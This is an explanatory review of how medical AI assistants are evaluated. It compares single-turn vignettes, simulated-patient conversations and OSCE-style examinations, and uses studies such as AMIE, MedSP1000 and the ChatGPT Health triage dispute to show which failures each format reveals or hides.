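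*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) used a program to turn questions from six medical examination sets into simulated patients, after discarding questions that didn't describe a patient's care. More than 90% of the questions in two sets passed this filter, but only 10% to 15% in three others. The model under test began with the patient's age and sex, had 20 turns to question the patient and request results, and then saw the examination question. All the models did worse in conversation. The drop was minimal for Claude Sonnet 4 and large for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and for Med42-v2, a model with extra medical training.

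The transcripts suggest that a good part of those two large losses had little to do with medicine. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes ended the conversation inappropriately, and Med42-v2 answered its own questions without waiting for the patient. In both cases, the model failed to follow the test's procedure. These failures would matter in a real product too, but a developer would fix them differently from poor history-taking.

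Oh and colleagues combine the two accuracies into one score by multiplying conversational accuracy by the ratio of conversational to written accuracy. This score can rank a model higher even if it gives fewer correct answers in conversation. In an invented example, a model that scores 90% on written questions and 65% in conversation gets 0.65 × 0.65 / 0.90 = 0.47, while a model that scores 60% on both gets 0.60. Reporting the two accuracies side by side avoids this problem.

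Two studies of current models from late 2026 reached different conclusions about whether a gap is inevitable. In Hx2Dx, the set of 1,000 published hospital cases, the model starts from a one-sentence referral. On each of up to 50 turns, it can question the patient, request an examination or test, or give a final diagnosis. A separate program returns the result from the original case report, or marks it unavailable if the hospital never did that test. Ravenda and colleagues found that every model did worse in this format than when given the complete case. The case reports go back to 1992, and a model trained on one may recognise it more easily from the full text than from a conversation, which would exaggerate the gap.

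*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports gains as well as losses on 333 cases written by clinicians. In the single-turn version, the model received the patient's complaint, its severity and duration, and the medical and family history. In the conversation, it had to ask for these within 32 steps. The table combines the diagnostic accuracy in conversation with the reported change from the single-turn version, which together imply the single-turn score.

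| Model | Single turn (implied) | Conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 80.2% | +12.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 63.9% | 29.4% | −34.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 64.2% | 18.0% | −46.2 |

The conversation let the models order tests, while the single-turn version included no test results, so GPT-5.4's gain doesn't show that talking to a patient beats reading a complete case. The DeepSeek models could also order tests, and their scores still fell sharply. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-pro scored nearly the same on the written intake alone but were 51 points apart in conversation.

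DeepSeek-v4-pro raised 87.8% of the topics that the clinicians had marked as essential, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.4, so poor questioning does not explain its result. It completed all the required clinical actions, such as ordering the right tests, in only 13.8% of cases, compared with 53.2% for GPT-5.4. It also had to issue a command to record its diagnosis. It probably had trouble operating the simulated clinic or using what it found there.

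The strongest models in the same test, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, each diagnosed 90.7% of the cases in conversation. They could therefore score at most 9.3 points higher on complete written cases, a gap about half the size of GPT-4's in CRAFT-MD with options. So the gap has narrowed for the best models on some tests, while other recent models still lose a third or more of their accuracy. These studies can't support a more precise estimate of the trend because each has its own cases, simulated patient and rules about medical tests.

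### When the user supplies every fact

In a medical conversation, an assistant has to get the facts and also use them as they arrive. The split instructions that Laban and colleagues used remove the difficulty of getting the facts, because the simulated user provides each piece whether or not the assistant asks. In one arithmetic problem, the user first says that a friend has sold a house and asks how much profit the friend made, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. Each of the six tasks, which included writing Python functions, querying databases and summarising documents, had 90 to 120 instructions.

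The average fall of 39% is relative to each model's score on complete instructions, and the size of the fall varies widely between tasks. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python functions, but from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The scoring also favored the conversations, because an assistant could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for its best one.

To separate lost ability from lost consistency, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and calculated two quantities from the scores:

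aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is the model's score on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between its scores on good and bad runs. Splitting the instructions across a conversation instead of giving them all at once lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 on good runs and from 70 to 20 on bad runs.

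For four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100, which weakens the distinction between losing ability in conversation and merely becoming erratic. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs with the complete instruction, but in only five of ten when the pieces arrive separately, its aptitude is 100 both times, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Its success rate has halved, but the whole drop is counted as lost consistency. The two measures do show that the models could still solve most of the problems in some runs, so a second attempt is often worthwhile.

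The transcripts suggest that the models tended to answer too soon. They guessed at details the user hadn't yet given, proposed a full solution, and then built on it after the real details arrived. Very little splitting was needed to cause this. When Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o's score on its bad runs fell from 81 to 38 with just two pieces. Scores rose by only about 1% when the models were warned that the user might give details gradually.

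Newer models do a little better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. The repeated experiment comes closest to a like-for-like measure of the trend, and it shows much slower improvement than the best medical results.

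Real users also change their minds, which the split instructions don't allow for. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests models including GPT 5.1 and 5.5 with users who revise a detail or switch requests partway through. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to the single-turn version. Revisions also make the task harder, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

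### Does the fall only show that information is missing?

A sceptic could argue that all these results are trivial, because a model with fewer facts gives worse answers, as any doctor would. The fall in accuracy would then not be evidence about the effect of conversation itself.

The models did nearly as well when the pieces of a split instruction arrived together as a list as they did with the complete instruction, so splitting alone does not explain the lower scores in conversation. Laban and colleagues also tried adding a last message that restated every piece and asked the assistant to try again. Scores improved but stayed below those for the complete instruction, even though that message contained the whole task, so the earlier exchanges must account for the difference.

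Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, turn this control into a definition. Write I(q) for the task-relevant information in a single prompt q, and I(u₁) to I(u_N) for the information in the user's N messages. The two versions are information-equivalent when

I(q) = I(u₁) ∪ I(u₂) ∪ … ∪ I(u_N)

Any difference in score then comes from how the facts arrive. Chen and colleagues tested whether training could remove this difference in five small open models. They first trained each model to wait or ask for missing facts until it had them all. They then trained it to match, at the end of a conversation, the answers its original version gave when it received all the facts at once. The training used no answers from a stronger model.

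They measure success by the share of the gap that training closes:

recovery = (conversation score after training − before) / (single-turn score − conversation score before)

If a model scores 80% in a single turn and 50% in conversation, and training raises its conversation score to 74%, it has recovered 24 of the 30 points it lost, or 80%. On arithmetic problems, the five models recovered between 75% and 100% of their losses. They could evidently solve the problems all along, but their behaviour in conversation lowered their scores. It is unclear whether the same training would help a large model take a medical history, because in these problems the model receives the facts without any skilled questioning.

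In medicine, most of GPT-4's drop in score in CRAFT-MD was associated with missing facts. A fact can be missing because the assistant never asked, which is a failure worth measuring, or because the simulated patient could not supply it, which is a fault in the test. Having a better interviewer question the same patient helps distinguish the two. Ravenda and colleagues found that weaker models close much of the gap with the strongest ones when the right questions are asked, so the simulated encounter must have been able to supply much of what those models had missed.

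Human interviewers provide a similar check. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave resident physicians and language models the same simulated patient, the same limit of 20 turns and the same 60 difficult cases. The residents diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and used 40% fewer turns. One model stopped after five turns and was right in 25% of cases. The simulated patients therefore had enough information for a person to do much better than the models, at least in many of the cases.

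A decline during a conversation is weaker evidence, because later questions may be harder. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) gave five models real patients' questions from an online forum, along with the same patients' follow-up questions. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. To test whether the model's earlier mistakes caused the decline, Munnangi and Savage replaced its previous replies with those of the physicians who had answered on the forum. Its score on the third question fell further, to 50.0. Of the five models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly better with the physicians' replies, gaining 3.6 points. Most of the decline seems to come from the follow-up questions themselves, which is a good reason to compare two versions of one case rather than two stages of one conversation.

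Medical evaluations still lack several controls. One is the split-instruction design, in which the patient supplies every fact without being asked. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a version that presents each case as a full text, as a list of pieces, and as a conversation of 4 to 16 turns. The model gets the question either at the start of the conversation or only in the last message. Comparing these two forms would show how much answering early lowers scores.

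A fair comparison also needs a written case that contains exactly what the assistant could have found out by asking. CRAFT-MD's vignettes include information that its models weren't instructed to ask about, which exaggerates the drop in score when the case becomes a conversation. The single-turn version that Fang and colleagues used contains less than the conversation could reveal, which can make a drop look like a gain.

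These studies also didn't have the same clinicians work through both versions of a case. The dermatologists in CRAFT-MD saw only vignettes, and the residents in *MedRoundsQA* were tested on conversations. If doctors also lost 15 or 20 points when they had to interview the simulated patient, a similar loss by an assistant would reflect the difficulty of taking a history by text more than any weakness specific to language models.

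## What do OSCE-style examinations of AI assistants show?

A correct diagnosis is only part of a good consultation, and an OSCE-style examination also scores the assistant's questions, explanation and safety advice, and the patient's experience. Suppose two assistants interview the woman with the sudden headache and both suspect a bleed. One tells her to call an ambulance, explains why she can't wait and asks who else could collect her son from school. The other lists a bleed as the most likely of five possibilities and leaves her to decide what to do. An OSCE-style examination can distinguish between them, whereas both would get full marks if only the diagnosis were scored.

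### AMIE and doctors in a text chat

The best-known examination of this kind tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that Google built to interview patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors on 159 cases from Canada, the UK and India. Trained actors played each patient twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order. The actors didn't know which was which. After each chat, AMIE or the doctor filled in a questionnaire about the case.

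Specialist physicians then rated the consultations on 32 scales, and the actors rated them on 26. Some scales came from the General Medical Council's patient questionnaire, which covers matters such as listening and explaining the condition. Others came from PACES, a set of clinical skills criteria that includes empathy and handling a patient's concerns, and from a list of best practices for building a relationship with patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it did better on 30 of the specialists' scales and 25 of the actors'. Many of the scales overlap, so these 55 results are not independent.

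The doctors were at a disadvantage because they were not used to seeing patients by live text chat. AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated online consultations in which it played both doctor and patient, according to an earlier version of the study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024). AMIE also played a critic that knew the right diagnosis and commented on the doctor's empathy, professionalism and repetitive questions, much as an examiner might. Medical students rehearse for OSCEs too, but the doctors in this study had not rehearsed on that scale. Tu and colleagues warn against treating the results as representative of usual practice.

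### Photographs, repeat visits and video

Google's later studies made the consultations more varied. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors sent skin photographs, heart tracings and laboratory results during the chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), AMIE and human clinicians took histories but left the medical advice to a supervising doctor. Summarising the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that AMIE matched or exceeded doctors when it had to interpret the images and documents, and prepared cases for the supervisor better than doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants did.

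A single consultation can't show whether a doctor changes a plan that isn't working, so *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* had each actor hold three chats about two days apart, with new information emerging along the way. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル*, a summary in Japanese, the study covered 100 cases and 21 doctors. AMIE reasoned about how to manage the illness as well as the doctors did, and its choices of tests and treatments were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines. The cases were designed around British guidelines, which favours a system built to follow guidelines, though following them is also part of a doctor's job.

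*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed much of the handicap of typing by using video. Ten American primary care doctors and a new version of AMIE each consulted on 100 cases. Twenty other doctors marked the consultations, partly against a 20-point checklist written for each case.

| Part of the checklist | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
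|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |
| Observation and examination | 74% | 47% |
| Overall | 83% | 68% |

AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the doctors. The actors tended to rate the doctors higher for rapport and partnership, but the difference was not statistically significant.

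Typing can't explain all of AMIE's lead, since the lead persisted when the doctors could talk. It is hard to measure how much typing contributed, because AMIE had also changed and the main study had no group of doctors who typed. The doctors also had to keep their cameras off, which may have reduced rapport. Only ten doctors took part, so the result may depend on who they were. The statistical tests don't account for this because they compared scores case by case.

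AMIE's lead over the doctors was widest in observation and examination. Doctors often relied on questions, while AMIE coached the actors through physical tests, such as one for arm weakness. When AMIE used text instead of video, its overall checklist score fell to 75%, with the largest loss in observation and examination. Its diagnoses were still about as accurate, so some of AMIE's lead may come from steps that earned marks without improving the diagnosis.

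### AMIE with real patients

In 2025, Brodeur and colleagues had 100 patients of a Boston clinic chat with an earlier, text-only version of AMIE in the days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched each chat and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk. The doctors never had to stop a chat, but they added a clarification or correction in three. Eight weeks after the appointments, reviewers worked out the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%.

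That 56% isn't comparable with the 91% in the video study. The two studies used different versions of AMIE, and an actor's case is written with a known diagnosis, while no diagnostic test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 real patients.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without knowing which was which. They found the overall quality similar but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. AMIE's clear lead in the text-chat OSCE therefore disappeared when clinicians worked in their usual way. However, the conditions favoured the clinicians, who could examine the patient, read the medical record and, in most cases, read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

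The patients also gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. An actor with an invented history has no private information to protect, so a simulation could miss such concerns. But physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's conversations more highly than physicians had in the original OSCE. The absence of safety stops is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how AMIE would handle riskier cases, because the study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints.

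### MedSP1000: from teaching script to simulated encounter

The cost of actors limits the number of cases in an OSCE. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) replaces both actors and examiners with language models. Its test, MedSP1000, has 1,638 cases and 24,602 scoring criteria, about 15 per case. A student would need 273 hours to sit all the cases at ten minutes each. With this many cases, case specificity is much less of a problem than in a student OSCE.

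The cases come from MedEdPORTAL, an open-access collection of peer-reviewed teaching materials. Each case is originally a set of documents for actors, students and examiners. An AI agent running on GPT-5.5 converts these documents as follows.

1. It checks that the case can work as a text simulation.
2. It makes four copies of the material and deletes from each whatever its reader must not see. The model under test gets the opening information, the simulated patient gets the script, a program called the environment controller gets the test results and later events, and the judge model gets the checklist.
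3. It looks for leaks, such as opening information that gives away a scored item.
4. It copies out each scoring criterion word for word and assigns it to one of six competencies used in American medical training.

Deleting text instead of rewriting it gives the agent little chance to invent facts. Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the converted cases and rated them 4.78 out of 5 on average.

During an encounter, the model under test speaks to the patient and lists any actions, such as ordering a scan. The environment controller returns a result if the source contains one and otherwise marks the request as unsupported. When the model signals that a stage is finished, the controller may advance the case, for instance to a sudden deterioration. The judge model then marks each criterion as met or missed.

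| Model | Patient care | Communication | Learning from practice | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 56.2% | 25.8% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.9% | 55.4% | 29.8% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.1% | 54.8% | 29.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 52.9% | 27.0% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 55.6% | 51.0% | 27.5% | 51.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | 47.9% | 37.2% | 17.1% | 40.0% |
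| MedGemma (medical) | 44.6% | 39.1% | 19.0% | 39.5% |

Every model did worst on learning from practice, which includes admitting errors and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. These criteria may mean less for an AI because a deployed model, unlike a student, doesn't usually learn from its conversations. The two medical models came last overall, which Liang and colleagues attribute partly to training aimed at single-turn questions. The seven models averaged 63.4% completion in emergency medicine but 47.8% in primary care, perhaps because emergencies follow clearer protocols.

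The transcripts show failures that a diagnosis score would not reflect. In a case about nutrition in pregnancy, GPT-5.5 took a detailed dietary history but never stated the recommended fish intake and did not answer the patient's last two questions. It met only two of the seven communication criteria. In another case, five copies of GPT-5.5 acted as a team of specialists treating a two-year-old with altered consciousness. They voted three to two to end the encounter before anyone had given fluids or checked the child's blood sugar.

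Some lost marks are less worrying. In a stroke case, GPT-5.5 gave a first dose of 20 mg of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The checklist required 10 mg, but American stroke guidelines allow 10 to 20 mg. The total of 60.4% is also hard to judge because Liang and colleagues tested no students or doctors on the same simulations. The scores could have been inflated because the source material is public, and a model may have seen some of the cases and checklists in training.

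### More scales, harder patients and an agenda

*MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) splits performance into 105 dimensions, such as clarity and medication safety, and scores each from 1 to 4. Some dimensions apply to every conversation and others only to certain kinds of visit. The scores show where each model is strong or weak. GPT-5, for example, generally led on clinical reasoning and safety, while o3 was slightly better on several aspects of communication. GPT-5's scores of 60% to 70% for core medical competence are better than they sound, because they correspond to about 3 on the original four-point scale. As with students, scoring more dimensions does not make up for testing on too few cases.

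*Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) separates the patient's behaviour from the clinical facts, so an evaluator can make the same patient terse, long-winded or convinced of a wrong diagnosis without changing the correct answer. This design could isolate the effect of a difficult manner, but the main published comparison used the standard, cooperative behaviour unless a case specified otherwise. It compared the company's own product with GPT-5, which was given only a brief instruction to act as a doctor and make a diagnosis. GPT-5 averaged less than one exchange per patient and still diagnosed 86.6% of cases correctly, compared with 91.3% for the product, which averaged almost 12. The opening information must often have been enough for a diagnosis, so diagnostic accuracy was a weak test of how well a system questions patients.

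Most simulated patients mainly answer questions, but those in *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) have an ordered agenda of questions, disclosures and decisions, each with a trigger. In one case, a patient who has had surgery for kidney cancer asks whether postponing a scan could delay detecting a recurrence. When the doctor proposes more frequent scans, the patient starts to worry about radiation. The assistant has to address both concerns and record a plan that is consistent with what it has said.

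To pass a case, an assistant must make sound clinical decisions, communicate well and use the clinic's software correctly in the same consultation. GPT-6 Astra did best in the main comparison but passed only 23.4% of cases. Clerical errors caused some of the failures. Claude Opus 5, at its highest effort setting, met the standard for clinical decisions in 41.7% of cases, compared with 30.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but passed only 4.0% overall, largely because its notes broke the required format.

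### Does the score mean the same for an AI?

Medical educators developed these examinations for people with limited time, so a student who uses one of the last questions to ask how a headache began probably knows why the answer matters. But an assistant that asks everything can earn the same mark without knowing which question was important. MedSP1000 sets no limit on turns, and most models met more criteria in longer encounters.

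A limit on time or turns forces the assistant to choose its questions. AMIE led the doctors in the video study even though its consultations were slightly shorter, averaging 8.9 minutes compared with 9.3. Evaluators can also count the errors that come with saying more. In TeleMedBench, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash asked about twice as many questions as GPT-6 Astra and had the highest pass rate for clinical decisions, but about 54% of its consultations contained a misleading or potentially harmful medical statement, compared with 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra's. The extra questions may not be the cause, since its replies were also much longer and so contained more claims that could be wrong.

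Unlimited patience is less clearly an unfair advantage. One actor in the video study liked not feeling rushed, and a real patient might value that just as much. Because an assistant doesn't tire, it may also stay patient in ordinary use more reliably than a doctor. But examiners could infer too much from this patience. Canadian doctors' communication scores predicted later complaints, while the AMIE studies provide no similar evidence that a warm manner predicts an assistant's conduct outside the examination.

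The lack of a physical examination changes what some marks mean. A student has to examine the patient correctly and notice abnormalities, whereas a model in MedSP1000 requests an examination and receives the findings in writing. This is reasonable for a chatbot that will never touch a patient, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of all-round clinical skill. Video restores part of the examination, but only for signs that actors can imitate. Although AMIE earned high marks in the OSCE, in separate automated tests it scored only 3% on nystagmus, a flickering of the eyes, and 24% on tremor.

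Doctors and actors scored AMIE in its OSCEs, but the four larger automated tests use language models as judges. One argument for this is that human examiners also make mistakes, and that a narrow yes-or-no criterion leaves little room for judgement. When clinicians reviewed 100 MedSP1000 encounters, including the judge's decisions, 97.7% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Zhu, Liu and colleagues had their judges score the same TeleMedBench consultations three times, and 90% to 94% kept the same overall verdict. This consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. Kozlova and colleagues did not validate their judge against independent physicians. Nagda and colleagues used automated scores to guide AMIE's development, but they conclude that such scores can't replace a randomised study with doctors, actors and human examiners.

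## Which failures does each method reveal, hide or create?

A written case can make a sound assistant look dangerous because of how the question is asked, and a simulated user can do the same by inventing a symptom. Each method also misses failures that the other reveals. A 2026 dispute over OpenAI's ChatGPT Health involved several of these problems.

### Where the 52% figure came from

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, February 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Five researchers began testing it two days after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added measurements such as vital signs or blood results. The researchers ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, for a total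 of 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care.

Few of the 960 affect the headline figure. Half the vignettes had two answers that counted as correct, often "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department". The emergency department was the only correct answer in just four vignettes. These described two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin.

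| Vignette | Under-triaged responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

The 16 variants of each vignette are almost the same case. Treating the four vignettes as the independent units gives a standard error of about 22 points for the total, compared with about 6 points if the 64 responses were independent. One of the journal's reviewers similarly objected that variations with little effect on the output don't amount to 960 tests.

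After another comment about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling these with the original 64 responses would lower the failure rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the cases didn't come from real users' messages. The contrast between the groups is more useful. ChatGPT Health recognised the obvious emergencies, but in the asthma case it described warning signs and then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

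### OpenAI's objection and the authors' reply

The exam-style prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters, state its confidence, and pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that this design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026), OpenAI argued that users are meant to add context by answering follow-up questions.

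The journal's reviewers had raised much the same point before publication. One suggested letting the model answer freely and then sorting its answers into the four levels. The same reviewer asked whether the team had tried other prompts, which it had not. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a forced choice makes results reproducible. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since a system that fails on clear, complete descriptions is unlikely to do better on muddled ones.

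The argument is reasonable about missing facts, and most models in the conversation studies lost accuracy when they had to ask for them. But it depends on the assumptions that the exam format itself causes no errors and that the assistant will learn nothing beyond the patient's first message.

### The same emergencies in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of the format. In the first version of their paper, which contained one small study, they concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. They withdrew that conclusion in the latest version, which adds a closer replication.

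In the first study, five models answered 17 scenarios that a doctor had developed with the help of language models. They chose the right disposition in 63.6% of responses under exam-style instructions and 70.1% without them, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. The difference was far larger in one asthma case. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every run when they could answer in prose, and two Claude models did so in both formats. The overall gain is weaker evidence than the asthma result, because the condition without exam-style instructions removed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) as well as the answer format.

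The second study used Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 vignettes and six models, and natural messages no longer had an advantage. Prose answers to patient-style messages scored 78.7%, slightly below the 81.8% for the original prompt. The format mattered much more for the four emergencies. The next table shows how many responses recommended the emergency department. Two numbers in a cell mean the two judge models disagreed.

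| Vignette | Original prompt, letter | Patient's wording, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient's wording, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 |
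| Under-triage rate | 17% | 21% | 35% | 50% |

The same six models, given the same facts, could therefore produce results close to the published 52% or to a third of it. The direction of the effect also varied by case. Forcing models to answer with a letter produced asthma failures in the first study and removed ketoacidosis failures in the second, so an evaluator can't correct for the format by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

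Instructions can change scores just as much. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues put several paragraphs of triage advice before the patient's message and asked for one of four dispositions, GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2% to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. They ran this test only once per case.

### Advice that depends on a check

Reading the prose answers explains many of the apparent failures. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models told the patient that this looked like ketoacidosis, to check glucose and ketones now, and to be seen today. They also said to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judge models were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they often recorded "within 24 to 48 hours". All 48 labels that counted as under-triage on the four emergencies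 were at that level. The scale has no option for same-day care, so a judge must label "be seen today" as either an emergency or a delay.

Such conditions were even more common in prose answers to the four emergencies (34 of 48, or 71%) than across all 60 vignettes (60%). In a conversation, the patient would report the glucose reading and the assistant could revise its advice, but a single-turn test ends before this can happen. When the model must answer with a letter, it can only give its best guess and cannot ask for the reading.

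Conditional advice may still be unsafe. A patient without a ketone meter has to notice the last clause, and a frightened one may remember only "be seen today". A doctor on the research team, who couldn't see the judges' labels, rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but that doesn't show what patients would do with them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a test with a second turn, in which the patient's replies follow a fixed script.

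The same audit casts doubt on part of the answer key. The doctor reviewed 15 disputed answers a second time. In all 15, the doctor's reading of what the model had literally recommended matched at least one judge's, but the doctor's own view of the right urgency fell within the key's accepted range in only six. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department, and 28 of the 33 original failures depend on that label. This is one doctor's opinion of a small, deliberately difficult sample, and the three doctors who set the key had agreed closely with each other.

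Because the replication collected new responses for each format, it leaves open why a model writes "be seen today" in prose but picks D from a list. The model may be giving the same advice in two notations, or it may be recommending more urgent care because the list offers nothing between tomorrow and the emergency department. A researcher would have to score the same reply under both systems to tell which. The judges' mistakes are a further complication because they affect the prose scores but not the letters.

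Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested general models, not ChatGPT Health itself. In the original data, the product under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes (25%) in their basic variant. It is fairer to compare the replication's 17% with this rate than with the 52%. The replication shows that the measured rate is unstable, but it can't show that the product is safe.

### Who writes the cases, and from what?

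Many tests of health advice reuse 45 vignettes from 2015, or the method behind them. Semigran and colleagues assembled the set to test symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that suggest a diagnosis or a level of care. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) explains that 15 of the cases are emergencies, 15 need a doctor less urgently and 15 need only self-care. The cases come from medical textbooks and similar material.

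Some case descriptions contain information that would make a symptom checker pointless. In the heart-attack case, the patient's doctor has already recorded an ECG with the typical changes. *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, an early test of ChatGPT, therefore put the cases into the words of a patient or relative and removed the test results. The rewriting sometimes removed too much. The original liver-failure case mentions that the whites of the woman's eyes are yellow. Her husband could have seen this, but the message written in his voice leaves it out.

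Conditional advice was scored more favorably in that test than in the ChatGPT Health replication. ChatGPT told a woman with worsening asthma to seek emergency care if she had difficulty breathing, and otherwise to see her doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The evaluators marked this correct because the vignette described her as short of breath. A judge told to ignore conditions might well have marked it as under-triage. When the advice was unclear, the evaluators also asked ChatGPT whether to go to the emergency department, a question that hints at the answer.

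Symptom checkers ask questions that a short vignette may not answer. For *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, two doctors had to add details such as the onset and severity of pain to the 45 cases. Without such additions, the person entering the case has to improvise. According to Kopka and Feufel, clinicians tend to draw on their expertise, while laypeople may guess or ignore the question.

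Evaluators can instead sample cases from people who are deciding whether to seek care. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, collected 8,794 posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. They drew posts at random until they had 45, using quotas to match the kinds of symptoms that people enter into symptom checkers. They left the wording unchanged except for typing errors and units. The argument for this approach is that a score generalises to the population that supplied the cases, and few patients describe their symptoms the way a textbook does.

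The preprint of the same study, *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models* (2024), reports that five language models from 2023 averaged 67.6% on these posts and 57.8% on the 2015 vignettes. Most of that gain seems to come from the mix of cases. The reported averages fit a set of 2 emergencies, 30 cases for a doctor and 13 for self-care, whereas the older set has 15 of each. On the older cases, the models were right about 66.7% of emergencies, 88.0% of cases for a doctor and 18.7% of self-care cases. With the new mix, those rates would give:

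(2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45 ≈ 67.0%

The models would therefore have gained about nine of the ten points even if the patients' own wording had made no difference. For symptom checkers, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 67.8%, and the same calculation accounts for only 3 of the 19 points. The rest could come from the cases or from changes in the apps, because other researchers had collected the older scores several years earlier.

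Representative sampling can also yield too few emergencies to measure under-triage. This sample had only two, so an evaluator who cares about missed emergencies needs a separate sample of them. Kopka and colleagues excluded posts with too little detail and posts of more than 1,000 characters. An assistant would have had to ask for more detail about the first group and pick out the relevant details in the second, so even these vignettes are a weak test of how it handles a difficult first message.

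### Failures that need a conversation

| Failure | Written case | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never asks for a decisive fact | Hidden, because the author supplies the fact | Visible if the disclosure rule holds the fact back |
| It settles on an answer too early | Hidden when all the facts arrive at once | Visible |
| It forgets something the user said earlier | Hidden | Visible |
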